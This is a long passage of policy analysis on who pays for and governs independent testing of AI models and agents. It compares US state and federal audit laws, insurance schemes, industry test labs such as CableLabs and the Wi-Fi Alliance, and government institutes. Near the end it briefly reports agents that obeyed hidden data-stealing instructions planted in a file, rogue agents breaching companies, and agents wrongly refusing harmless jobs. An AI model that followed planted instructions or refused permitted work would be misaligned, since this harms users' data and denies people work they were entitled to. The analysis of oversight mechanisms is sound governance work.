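There are now legal alternatives to voluntary standards. Most are based on "regulatory markets", a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a professor of AI alignment and governance, in which governments license private regulators and AI developers must pay one of them. Supporters argue that private verifiers understand the technology better than officials do and can update their methods faster. After the July hacking, Hadfield and Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argued for outside checks in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026).

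Illinois was the first to make an audit compulsory, through SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. From January 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must commission a yearly audit from an independent third party and publish a summary, according to MINT Research. Because the developer must "annually retain" the auditor, it also chooses the auditor.

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, tells the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating IVOs. It does not require anyone to have an audit. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO "may accept payment from a party being assessed at reasonable market rates" but must refuse terms that make the payment, or its amount, depend on the result. The agency must consider whether an applicant keeps its financial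 relationships from affecting its judgement and whether its operations and management are independent of the firm it assesses. A designated IVO must report relevant changes in its funding every year. The agency can suspend or terminate an IVO, and conflicts of interest are among the grounds it must consider.

The ban on result-dependent fees removes D and leaves R, as the EU's rules for notified bodies do. "Reasonable market rates" may also be a poor safeguard. In Gujarat the market rate for an audit was below the cost of taking the measurements, because the plants wanted only the paperwork. The law sets no minimum fee and no limit on the share of an IVO's income that can come from one client, although the agency could add such a limit to its criteria. The agency must also convene working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, so the firms that pay for assessments will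 help to identify the standards.

AB 1405, which Newsom signed the same day, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

The most detailed rules are in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. It has two separate schemes, one for "large" developers and a stricter one for "very large" developers, which must comply with both. The table compares both schemes with the Californian law, using the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

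| | California's SB 813 | FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | FRONTIER Act, licensed IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law | Bill | Bill |
| Who must use it | Nobody | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Who chooses the tester | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
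| Pay that depends on the result | Banned | Banned | Left to later regulations |
| Other financial ties | The state considers how the IVO manages them | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The IVO must show independence from the AI industry |
| What the public sees | The IVO's yearly report on methods and funding, possibly redacted | A summary and a redacted report | A summary and a redacted report, with official review of disputed redactions |

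The ban on financial interests in section 4(c) would apply to a developer that owned shares in its auditor. It evidently does not cover fees, because the next sentence of the bill allows them. It is unclear whether free credits or a standing offer of research access would count as financial interests, and for an organisation like METR that question matters more than share ownership.

Section 5, on licensed IVOs, contains no rule on pay. The bill instead requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosure of IVOs' funding and revenue. To get a licence, a verifier would have to demonstrate "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". Read strictly, that would exclude a firm that depends on developers' fees, yet the bill assumes that very large developers will retain these firms. The regulations would have to reconcile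 the two. The usual answer is to limit the share of revenue from any one client, but Brundage and colleagues doubted that auditors could meet such a limit with so few developers to serve.

The bill is stronger on p than most certification schemes. At least every six months, an IVO must send its assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot suppress an unfavorable one. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings. These extra assessments resemble Gujarat's back-checks, except that the bill sets no minimum frequency and does not require a different IVO to do the work. The government could also see unredacted reports, so officials could check whether a developer had removed too much from the public version.

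The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an independent verification organisation (IVO) if models it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of risk reduction. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure resulted from the developer not making that correction. Revocation would not require proof of dishonesty, so carelessness and bias would carry the same penalty. However, an IVO could protect itself by listing every conceivable weakness in every report, leaving regulators to work out which warnings were serious.

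An IVO can lose its licence but faces little financial risk. Section 5 makes licensed IVOs immune from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model they assessed. The only exception is death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Actions consistent with an IVO's legal duties do not count as wilful misconduct. These terms would rule out a bill like TÜV Rheinland's for the PIP implants, which might make any certifier more careful. The sponsors presumably feared that nobody would take on the work without immunity. But immunity leaves the loss of a licence as the main deterrent, and if only two or three IVOs held one, the Under Secretary might hesitate to take it away. The Government Accountability Office would at least have to report to Congress each year on the number and independence of IVOs.

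Connecticut's 2026 AI law creates a pilot in which the consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs. Certification by one of them would help a company defend itself against a lawsuit without protecting it completely. Weil (2026) describes the pilot in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* and adds that Virginia has told a state commission to study the model. Because certification would help in court, companies would have more to gain from finding a lenient IVO.

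Gabriel Weil's essay of 29 July is out of date on California. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, reports that SB 813 had failed and describes the bill as shielding developers from liability if they met the standards of a privately run body. An early version did contain something like this. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Legislators dropped the presumption, and under the law Newsom signed, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but does not settle it. Weil's objection about the shield therefore applies to Connecticut more than to California, but the objection about who chooses and pays the verifier still applies to both.

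### Making an insurer hire the evaluator

Weil, who is also a fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, would replace IVOs with compulsory liability insurance. Each developer would have to carry a minimum amount of cover for harm its models cause. The insurer would assess the risk itself or hire an evaluator to do so, and could make cover conditional on fixing faults. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay their claims, but it would not have to judge whether a model was safe. Weil thinks that if officials had to make that judgment well enough to police IVOs, it would defeat the purpose of outsourcing.

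Suppose a developer's safeguards have a fault with a 2 per cent chance each year of causing $500 million in damage. An insurer that overlooks the fault to keep the client takes on expected claims of $10 million a year. A paid verifier that overlooks it loses money only if someone traces the harm back to its assessment and penalises it. The insurer has to pay claims whether or not this happens, so its expected loss does not depend on p, the chance that someone discovers the lenient assessment.

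Developers could still shop around for a low estimate of their risk. If five insurers make honest but imperfect estimates of the same risk, the lowest is typically a little more than one standard deviation below the average, and the developer will favour the insurer that made it. But that insurer bears the losses if its estimate was too low, and it can raise the price when the policy comes up for renewal a year later. When a rating agency overrated a CDO, the investors who bought it bore the losses, with no later adjustment to the price they had paid.

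Weil accepts that the scheme works poorly for very large disasters. If a fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion, the expected harm to society is $100 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $100,000. The insurer then has no financial reason to spend more than $100,000 a year looking for the fault. For such risks, insurers would have little more at stake than paid auditors. Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, make them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight for the most extreme risks. He also suggests making all developers share the cost of a catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do.

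Trout (2024) proposed handling disasters through a public scheme instead. Developers who train models with more than a set amount of computing power would have to take part and pay a fee for each training run, and independent experts would model the risks. Trout recommended basing the fee on effective compute, which officials could measure without judging a model's safety. A fee based only on effective compute would charge careful and careless developers the same amount for the same run, so the incentive to be careful would have to come from elsewhere.

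A more immediate objection is that insurers do not seem to want to cover AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, and another insurer, Mosaic, has called the technology too much of a "black box" (Tech Policy Press, *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*). *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, explains that insurers cannot see which models their clients run, how they govern them or whether their claimed safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers learned to price the risk without building any way to verify security.

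Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches and nuclear reactors before they had any history of losses, and that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. When evidence is limited, an insurer can charge more, which gives developers a reason to open their systems to evaluators. Compulsory insurance would also give insurers more power to demand access from developers than they have over ordinary businesses that use chatbots.

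The history of cyber insurance supports the critics on speed. According to a LawAI post, early policies mostly covered data breaches because state laws required companies to report them, which gave insurers some data. Companies kept other attacks secret, so insurers could not tell how often they happened. If the same holds for AI, insurers will need compulsory incident reports before they can price policies well. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the government within 72 hours, but the reports would be confidential and Congress would receive only anonymised totals. Insurers would need access to at least some of the detail.

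Insurers might also pay for cross-testing that no single developer would fund. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant gets no reward for also protecting the neighbours, but an insurer that covers the whole street does, as another LawAI post points out. An insurer that covered several AI developers would likewise gain from knowing how their agents behave together. If each developer had a different insurer, both insurers would pay for accurate tests of a pair of agents but would disagree over which agent was at fault, because that verdict would decide which of them paid the claim. A host that took insurers' money would need the same protection for its rule for assigning blame as one that took developers' money.

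## Member fees: test hosts run by industry associations

Developers could also pay jointly for tests that no single developer or insurer would fund. Makers of network equipment have done this for decades, because a router that cannot exchange data with other firms' routers is hard to sell. They join an association, pay dues and bring their products to a shared laboratory where rivals' products are already running. The money still comes from vendors, but each firm pays only part of the budget, so it has less influence over the tester than a client who pays for a whole test.

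### Dues, fees and borrowed equipment

The University of New Hampshire InterOperability Laboratory (UNH-IOL) has tested networking products since 1988. It says more than 100 students work there alongside the permanent staff. The laboratory runs 38 testing services, each for one technology, and the companies that join a service share its cost through yearly dues. UNH-IOL's *IPv6 Testing Services Testing Membership Proposal* (2017) set the dues at $25,000 for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing system. Nonmembers could buy a package of tests for $10,000 or $15,000, depending on how much it covered. Members could test several products, one at a time, and repeat tests for free, so joining was cheaper for a company that needed the larger package twice.

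Besides paying fees, members contribute equipment and engineers' time. Under UNH-IOL's *Usage Agreement Document* (2018), an annual member that schedules tests must lend the laboratory an equivalent product for at least 18 months, keep it up to date and name an engineer to deal with faults. The borrowed products form a "test bed" that other members can test their own products against. UNH-IOL's *Membership* describes it as a multi-million-dollar reserve that no single company could practically maintain. Members also send engineers to group test events, where each firm operates its own product. These events are mostly free for members.

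The Wi-Fi Alliance, which owns the Wi-Fi CERTIFIED mark, combines dues with a charge for each product. These were the dues on the Wi-Fi Alliance's *Membership* page in 2025:

| Membership | Yearly dues | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | $25,000 | Certifying new products, joining task groups, voting at the annual meeting |
| Small Business Introductory Participant | $7,725 | Certifying new products, joining task groups |
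| Implementer | $6,000 | Certifying products that contain another member's certified module, unmodified |
| Small Business Introductory Implementer | $2,575 | The same as Implementer |

On the usual path, a new product costs another $5,000 plus the laboratory's own charge, according to the Wi-Fi Alliance's *Test and certify products*.

CableLabs, the cable television and broadband industry's research laboratory, collects dues from the cable operators that buy the equipment, in proportion to their cable revenue. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* says that equipment manufacturers cannot join. Manufacturers pay only when they submit a device. For the newest generation of cable modems, the price starts above $200,000, according to Fierce Network's *CableLabs will begin DOCSIS 4.0 certification later this month*. DOCSIS is the standard that lets modems from different makers work on the same cable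 network.

### How dues turn into influence

A board seat is a member's most direct route to influence over an association. The bylaws of the FiRa Consortium (2023), an association for short-range radio technology, let each Sponsor member appoint a director and allow at most 17 Sponsors. Contributors, the next tier down, have one vote each but no guaranteed board seat. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *CSA Corporate Governance Framework* (2026) gives each Promoter member a voting director, and the board has the final say on the association's standards. A Promoter can therefore vote, through its director, on the rules that its own products must meet.

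Some founders keep their board seats for as long as they remain members. SATA-IO is the industry association for a standard that connects disk drives to computers. Its *Bylaws of Serial ATA International Organization* entitle Intel, Dell, PMC-Sierra and Seagate to appoint one director each on those terms, while the other members elect five. Companies with a director pay special dues in addition to ordinary dues. Changing the number of directors requires a unanimous board vote, so any of the four could block an attempt to dilute its vote.

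The Wi-Fi Alliance also has a Sponsor tier, but its public price list omits the fee. Cablefax's *Huawei, LG and Samsung Join Wi-Fi Alliance* reported that the three new Sponsors had each appointed a director. They joined 13 other Sponsors, including Apple, Cisco, Intel and Microsoft. The association had nearly 400 members at the time, so if all 16 Sponsors could appoint a director, about 4 per cent of the members chose the directors.

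Influence over the test plan is harder to see. Each company has one vote in a Wi-Fi Alliance task group, but it can send as many delegates as it likes to the three meetings a year, and a firm with ten engineers in the room will draft more of the text than a firm with one. Contributors and the small-business Participants also take part in polls on which certification programmes should come first, but Implementers, which mostly buy other members' modules, do not.

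Members also decide what outsiders learn. At UNH-IOL, a company may publish its own results but may not release negative information about another company without a written agreement, with some exceptions, such as when it found the fault independently. The Wi-Fi Alliance's laboratories send itemised results to the member in confidence. This secrecy is reasonable, because firms would not bring unfinished products to a place where rivals could advertise their faults, but it also prevents buyers from finding out which products failed.

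A member's threat to leave is weaker than a client's threat to leave a commercial laboratory. ProPublica's *Wi Fi Alliance* reproduces the association's tax filings, which show that its programmes brought in $18.2 million in 2022. A Contributor's dues are 0.14 per cent of that. A Contributor that also certified 20 new products would pay $125,000, or 0.7 per cent, excluding laboratory charges. The future business R that one member can withhold, in the inequality D + R > p × L, is therefore small. Leaving also hurts the member, since its certificates lapse once it is no longer in good standing, and many service providers ask for certified products. Several large members leaving together would be much more serious, particularly as the Alliance spent $3.3 million more than it received in 2022.

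Fees affect influence by limiting which companies take part, so a small firm's product can be missing from the test bed even if nobody votes to exclude it. A company with a single new product pays the Wi-Fi Alliance $30,000 as a Contributor, while one with 20 products pays $6,250 for each. An introductory small-business rate lowers the first figure to $12,725. A modem maker with little capital may not be able to pay CableLabs $200,000.

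### New Hampshire: a university in charge

UNH-IOL has no board for its members to sit on. Under the University System of New Hampshire's *Industrial Consortia* policy, a university office is responsible for writing and signing agreements with industrial members and for making sure the agreements serve the university's interests. Those interests include training students, so the laboratory has a purpose besides pleasing its members.

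Members vote on changes to the usage agreement. The staff circulate a proposal, members have 30 days to respond, and silence counts as approval. A major change needs a two-thirds majority and a minor one a simple majority. If 90 members receive a major proposal, and 10 vote for it, 25 vote against it and 55 do not answer, it passes with 72 per cent, although most of those who replied opposed it. The rule favours the laboratory's staff, who draft the proposals, over any small group of members with strong views. The staff can also raise fees once a year after a comment period.

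The laboratory reports which tests a product passed but does not certify it. A member whose product passed every test may advertise that result with the exact product and test versions, but may not call the product "certified" or claim to be the first or only company to pass. If a member at a group event thinks that a fault lies in someone else's product, the staff send a description of the problem to the technical contacts for every product involved. Engineers from the rival firms then have to work out which product is at fault, and they can keep the answer among themselves.

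This works because everyone gains from a quick repair. The usage agreement reads, "Lack of interoperability hurts all companies." Verdicts with legal or commercial consequences would put the staff under more pressure, and UNH-IOL does some work of that kind. It also tests products for certification schemes run by industry forums and has ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation for two kinds of IPv6 test.

### The Wi-Fi Alliance: staff decide, members pick the laboratory

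The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Certification Process Overview* (2020) describes certification in five steps. The member applies to the Alliance, then picks any authorised laboratory and agrees a price with it. The laboratory tests two samples that the member sends, and reports a pass or fail to both the member and the Alliance. If the product fails, the member can change it and pay for another test, as often as necessary. The Alliance's staff then review the results and decide whether to certify.

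Member companies do not vote on individual products, so they cannot block a rival's certificate or grant one to a friend. But the laboratories compete for members' business, much as American product safety laboratories do. The Alliance trains the laboratories' staff and may call in a tested product for an audit, which raises p, the chance of discovering a false pass.

Repeat-test fees give the laboratory an unusual incentive to fail products, because a failure brings in more money than a pass. D, the extra income from a pass, is therefore negative. InternetNews' *The Testing Before the Test* reported in the early years of the scheme that 25 to 30 per cent of products failed the first round, and that vendors paid again for each retest. The Alliance had just authorised the New Hampshire laboratory to check products before the official test, which the laboratory said it had been doing since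 before the certification scheme existed. But a member that disliked a strict laboratory could take its next product elsewhere, which gave laboratories a reason to be lenient.

Some products are certified without going to an independent laboratory. According to the Wi-Fi Alliance's *Certification* page, a member may test a product at its own site if the product is built on already tested components, and copies of a certified product need no test. Nordic Semiconductor's *Wi-Fi Alliance recognized test laboratories* adds that the Alliance accredits some chip suppliers to test their own products. These arrangements make sense for a laptop that differs from the previous model only in its case, but they rely on the member's judgement that nothing important has changed.

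### CableLabs: the buyers decide

CableLabs comes closest to putting the people who suffer from a bad product in charge. Its directors are mostly chief executives and other senior officers of member companies, and it describes itself as existing for the benefit of the cable industry. Under the rules in CableLabs (2017), manufacturers first test their own devices, an audit test follows, and certification boards made up of operators' technical staff then make every decision. The operators have to deal with any approved modem that disrupts their networks.

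By the ISO/IEC definition, this makes CableLabs closer to a second-party tester, which has a user's interest in the product, than to a third party. A neutral body does not always have the best incentives. Manufacturers can still influence the rules by joining, for free, the working groups that draft specifications and test plans, but they do not sit on the boards that judge the results.

A CableLabs subsidiary called Kyrio carries out the tests. FierceVideo's *CableLabs cedes testing and certification to for-profit arm Kyrio* reported that the same board would still make certification decisions after testing moved to Kyrio, so the company that earns the fees does not issue the certificates. Kyrio's pricing has changed several times. Next TV's *Kyrio Takes Over CableLabs Certification Testing Program* reported that the price for the previous generation of modem was $120,000 per submission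 and $30,000 per update, and later changed to $50,000 for a first phase and $60,000 for a second. For the newest modems, Fierce Network reported that vendors could update a device as often as needed at no extra charge. Under a fixed price, each failure gives Kyrio more work but no more revenue. Since July 2025, however, the price list on CableLabs' *DOCSIS® Certification* has had separate columns for device updates, which suggests that vendors may again have to pay when a device fails.

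CableLabs also sets its requirements before testing begins. CableLabs (2025) scheduled certification periods of about three months each up to March 2027, and a device must meet only the requirements issued roughly ten weeks before its period starts. A member therefore cannot get a new requirement adopted after seeing which rival has applied.

CableLabs tests whether a device follows the specification, not how well it performs, so a household can still buy a certified modem that is slow. An operator might also welcome a delay to a device that competes with its favoured supplier's. The operators' refusal may not be final, because the rules provide for appeals and CableLabs' *Digital Certificate Authorization Agreement* (2025) also treats a device as compliant if CableLabs itself determines that it follows the specification.

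| | UNH-IOL | Wi-Fi Alliance | CableLabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who governs | The university | A board with directors appointed by Sponsor members | A board of cable company executives |
| Who writes the tests | Laboratory staff and industry forums | Members' task groups | Working groups of operators and manufacturers |
| Who chooses the laboratory | The member joins this one | The manufacturer | CableLabs |
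| Who can refuse a certificate | Nobody, since it does not certify | The Alliance's staff | Boards of operators' technical staff |
| What outsiders see | Reports that the tested firm releases | Certified products, unless the member opts out | Approved devices |

### Associations of AI developers

AI developers already have associations, though none was set up mainly to test rival agents against each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. That October, the forum and several philanthropic donors announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million to pay outside researchers, for example to develop new evaluations. METR's six-day inquiry at OpenAI used about $400,000 in credits, so the fund's initial money would have paid for the computing in about 25 such inquiries.

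The Frontier Model Forum's later report on third-party assessments lists three uses for outside testers: confirming a developer's own work, examining a model with different methods, and supplying missing expertise. It also acknowledges that there are few qualified assessors, that results are hard to compare without technical standards, and that repeating a test requires a nearly identical version of the model. But it leaves each developer to engage assessors at the times and depths it judges most useful, and it describes current practice without prescribing any minimum. The forum's members have different aims for outside testing, so they probably could not have agreed on a document that went further.

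MLCommons, the consortium behind the MLPerf speed tests for AI hardware, is a better example of rivals checking one another. Companies run the tests themselves, and before the results are published, other companies that have submitted results can check whether a competitor has broken the rules. This works better for speed, which another firm can measure again, than for judging which of two agents behaved badly.

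The Linux Foundation, which manages many open-source projects, set up the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 to look after shared agent software, including the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools. Linux Foundation projects usually let top-tier members appoint directors who control the budget, and leave technical decisions to a separate committee. A test host with this structure would keep its directors from choosing test scenarios, though the separation would help less if most of the committee worked for the companies that appointed the directors.

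### What rivals will not police

An industry association protects well against favouritism toward one member. If a host secretly dropped a scenario that made one developer's agents look bad, the other members would be at a disadvantage, and they have engineers who could notice. These rivals raise p in the inequality at no cost to the host. The regulators in Gujarat and New York had no helpers with such a strong motive.

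The same rivals have little reason to object to a test that is too easy for all of them. Suppose ten developers have one vote each, and someone proposes the clinic scenario from *Worse Together* in which patients give their facts over several calls. If only three developers' agents handle it well, the other seven can vote it down. Such votes tend to select tests that most members can already pass. UNH-IOL's rule on silence would not help, because four objections out of ten would be enough to block a major change, and with so few members and so much at stake, every member would reply.

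The three developers with better agents would still want the harder test because it would set their products apart. An association can weaken that motive by restricting what members may advertise. UNH-IOL, for example, bars members from claiming to be the only company to pass. The rule prevents conflict among members, but an AI host that copied it would remove one of the few rewards for proposing a difficult scenario.

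How much member funding matters depends on who is harmed by a failure. When two routers cannot communicate, angry customers return them, so the makers want a demanding test. When an agent cancels another user's job, its own user may be satisfied. The person harmed is not a customer of the firm responsible, so a test that overlooked such failures could suit every member.

Some of these hosts' practices would also work differently with software. A company that leaves UNH-IOL has 24 months to collect its equipment, which stays the company's property until then, but a developer that leaves an agent test bed can cut off access the same day unless a contract prevents it. Unlimited repeat tests are reasonable for a radio whose maker has fixed a fault. An agent's results vary from run to run, so one with a 40 per cent chance of passing would have a 92 per cent chance of passing at least once in five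 attempts, without any improvement.

The most readily available remedy is to give buyers control of the tests, as CableLabs does. Companies that run agents in their clinics, shops or software projects would be affected by the failures, and could outvote developers on the choice of scenarios. But these companies are harder to organise than cable operators, which are few and each buy equipment on a large scale. A firm that uses agents for its appointments would also benefit from the tests whether or not it paid dues. American accounting standard-setters eventually replaced voluntary donations with a compulsory levy, and the European standards body ETSI runs some of its test events partly on public money.

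## Public money: government test bodies and subsidised events

When taxpayers fund a tester, no vendor can threaten to take its fees elsewhere. The extra fee for a pass (D) and the future business a client could withhold (R) both drop out of the inequality D + R > p × L. But a public tester faces other pressures, because its budget usually comes up for approval every year, ministers can rewrite its mandate or replace its head, and firms may refuse to hand over what it wants to test.

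A developer's refusal would particularly harm a host that tests AI agents together. If ten developers each supply one agent and one developer withdraws, the host loses a tenth of the agents but a fifth of the pairs it could test.

### ETSI Plugtests

Public money can support test events without paying for a permanent laboratory. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, runs about eight "Plugtests" a year, where vendors test their products together. According to ETSI's *Testing and interoperability*, any company can take part, member or not, and ETSI works with its members to choose events that match market demand.

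The European Union and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), a group of four countries outside the EU, share the cost of several of these events. ETSI's *NG eCall Plugtests 2026* describes a five-day event in Ljubljana in June 2026 for the newest version of eCall, the system through which a car calls the emergency services after a crash. It took place at the offices of a phone company, Telekom Slovenije, and was free to attend, so even a vendor too small for CableLabs' prices could afford to go. Another event, on credentials for the EU's digital identity wallet, ran remotely for four weeks, a format that would also suit software agents. Two industry associations joined the European Commission and EFTA in supporting a series on railway communications.

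ETSI reported 88 per cent interoperability at an event on NGSI-LD, a standard for exchanging data between systems. Participants also found ambiguous clauses in the standard and proposed clearer ones. Events like this would help with failures such as the one in the game with the light, where the two developers needed a shared convention more than a verdict. They are less useful for warning buyers, because a firm with a bad product can choose not to attend.

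### Euro NCAP

Euro NCAP crash-tests new cars and gives them star ratings. According to RAC's *What is Euro NCAP?*, Britain's transport department and the Transport Research Laboratory launched it in 1996, and it moved to Brussels in 1998 after the EU, the Swedish road authority and motoring organisations had come to back it. Euro NCAP now lists European governments, motoring clubs, consumer organisations and insurance bodies among its members, so no single minister can close it.

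Car makers can read the test protocols in advance, but Euro NCAP's *Car safety testing* explains that the organisation controls the selection of cars and sends them to independent laboratories. It also raises its requirements every three years. If dealers do not yet sell a car, Euro NCAP's *The Car Selection Explained* says that staff may go to the factory and pick cars at random, or draw vehicle identification numbers at random from a list that the maker supplies. A maker that wanted to cheat would have to prepare every car on the list. The maker still has a little influence, because it writes the list and may ask for a newer part if it has since changed the production model.

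Manufacturers are not legally required to take part in Euro NCAP's tests, but about 90 per cent of models go through them, according to What Car?'s *What is Euro NCAP and how does it work?*. A car that only just met the legal minimum would score the equivalent of one star out of five. The ratings can be much stricter than the law because they influence buyers without determining which cars may be sold.

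A host could copy part of this for AI agents already on the market by buying ordinary subscriptions through accounts the developer would not recognise. For unreleased agents, it would need the developer's help, as Euro NCAP needs the factory's. A random draw would add little protection there, since copies of a program are identical and the developer could prepare one special version for the test.

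### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests new AI systems and researches their risks. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for it in October. Even if a pound were worth only one dollar, that would cover the computing costs of 300 inquiries like METR's at OpenAI.

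The same package put £100 million of public money into an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, so it will not judge its donors' models, whereas a test host funded this way would.

The institute can be blunt. In late November 2026 its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems. This warning suited Burnham, who was calling for international action, so it is weak evidence of what happens when the institute's findings embarrass a minister. Taylor's *The UK's AI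 Security Institute* (2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. If its access to models depends on developers' goodwill, it has a reason not to look like a future regulator.

Governments have changed these bodies' names and tasks. In February 2025, seven months after a change of government, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the Biden-era US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which belongs to the Commerce Department. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the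 centre to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards.

The centre's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. By November the centre still had no permanent leader and, despite its public funding, had stopped publishing reports, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026).

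Developers' participation is also voluntary. In August 2026, weeks after rogue agents had breached several companies, the White House completed a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, but it does not require developers to take part (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026). A bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding passed the House science committee in June (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A statute would make the centre harder to abolish or redirect, but it would not guarantee its funding, because an authorisation only permits spending and Congress still has to provide the money each year.

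In July 2026 NIST started a separate programme that comes closer to a neutral comparison service. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* explains that developers can submit models for testing on data they never see, so they cannot train on the questions. Outside researchers can contribute datasets on which NIST tests leading models, so developers do not control the choice of tasks. The programme starts with models that interpret images and video in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST says that a published result is not a government endorsement.

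Staff have moved between public testers and developers in both directions. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, joined Anthropic after leaving in 2025. Neither move shows that anyone softened a test. The EU's three-year rule for notified bodies would cover people who join a tester from a developer, as Christiano did, but not those who leave for one, as Kelly did.

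### The EU's expert panel

The EU relies less on developers' goodwill. Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. If the developer refuses, the office can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Stan reports that the EU appointed 60 experts to its scientific panel on AI in June 2026. The Act requires them to be independent of every AI provider. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a formal alert, which can lead to an evaluation.

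These powers deal with refusal better than anything in Britain or the United States. But they were written for supervising one developer's model at a time, and nobody has yet tried to use them to make two rivals' agents take the same test. The panel's members can alert the Commission, but the Commission decides whether to investigate, and it also has to consider trade relations with the developers' home countries.

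### The joint tests of AI agents

The nearest public precedent for a neutral host is a series of joint testing exercises by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are government bodies from nine countries and the EU. The first two exercises took place in November 2024 and February 2025, according to the AI Security Institute. The third, on agents, followed in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

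*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in full. Every member of the network except the United States took part, although the cybersecurity tests used code that CAISI had written.

| | Fraud and data leaks | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | Singapore | United Kingdom |
| Who ran the agents | Singapore, with extra variations by France and South Korea | United Kingdom, EU AI Office and Australia |
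| Models behind the agents | One closed, one open | Two open |
| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | 119 hacking exercises, ten attempts at each |
| Other members' work | Translating tasks and marking results | Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped with analysis |

Each government seems to have contributed in kind, through its own staff and computing. Singapore contributed the most to the first strand, since it ran the main tests and wrote the marking guides, while the others supplied native speakers. Three of the four models were open (anyone could download them), so their developers could not have blocked the tests. The developers also had little reason to try, because the report identifies the models only as A, B, E and F.

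In the fraud and data-leak tests, an agent might receive a request to find a fake passport, or a harmless job in which a file contained hidden instructions to steal the user's data. On average, Model A passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and Model B about 23 per cent. These figures are rough because there were only 156 tasks, each run once, so chance alone gives a pass rate near 46 per cent a standard error of about 4 points. The failures also included refusals of harmless jobs and some technical breakdowns, as well as unsafe behaviour.

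The governments had more trouble agreeing on what counted as a pass. Markers disagreed about whether it was harmful to unblock a website, or to send personal data to a doctor without making it anonymous. Some left doubtful cases unclassified where others insisted on a verdict. The institutes settled many of these cases through discussion, which was easier than it would have been for rival developers because nobody's sales depended on the answer.

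The better of the two AI judges disagreed with the human markers in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. They were usually too lenient. When an agent began a harmful job and then paused to ask a question, people marked it as a failure, but some judges passed it because the job was unfinished. Newer models are probably better judges, but these rates are still a reason to check Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on consent in *Worse Together*.

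The cybersecurity strand varied the test conditions one at a time. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success, while rewording the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference. This fits the clinic results in *Worse Together* and suggests that a host should put more effort into agreeing on scenarios than into standardising settings.

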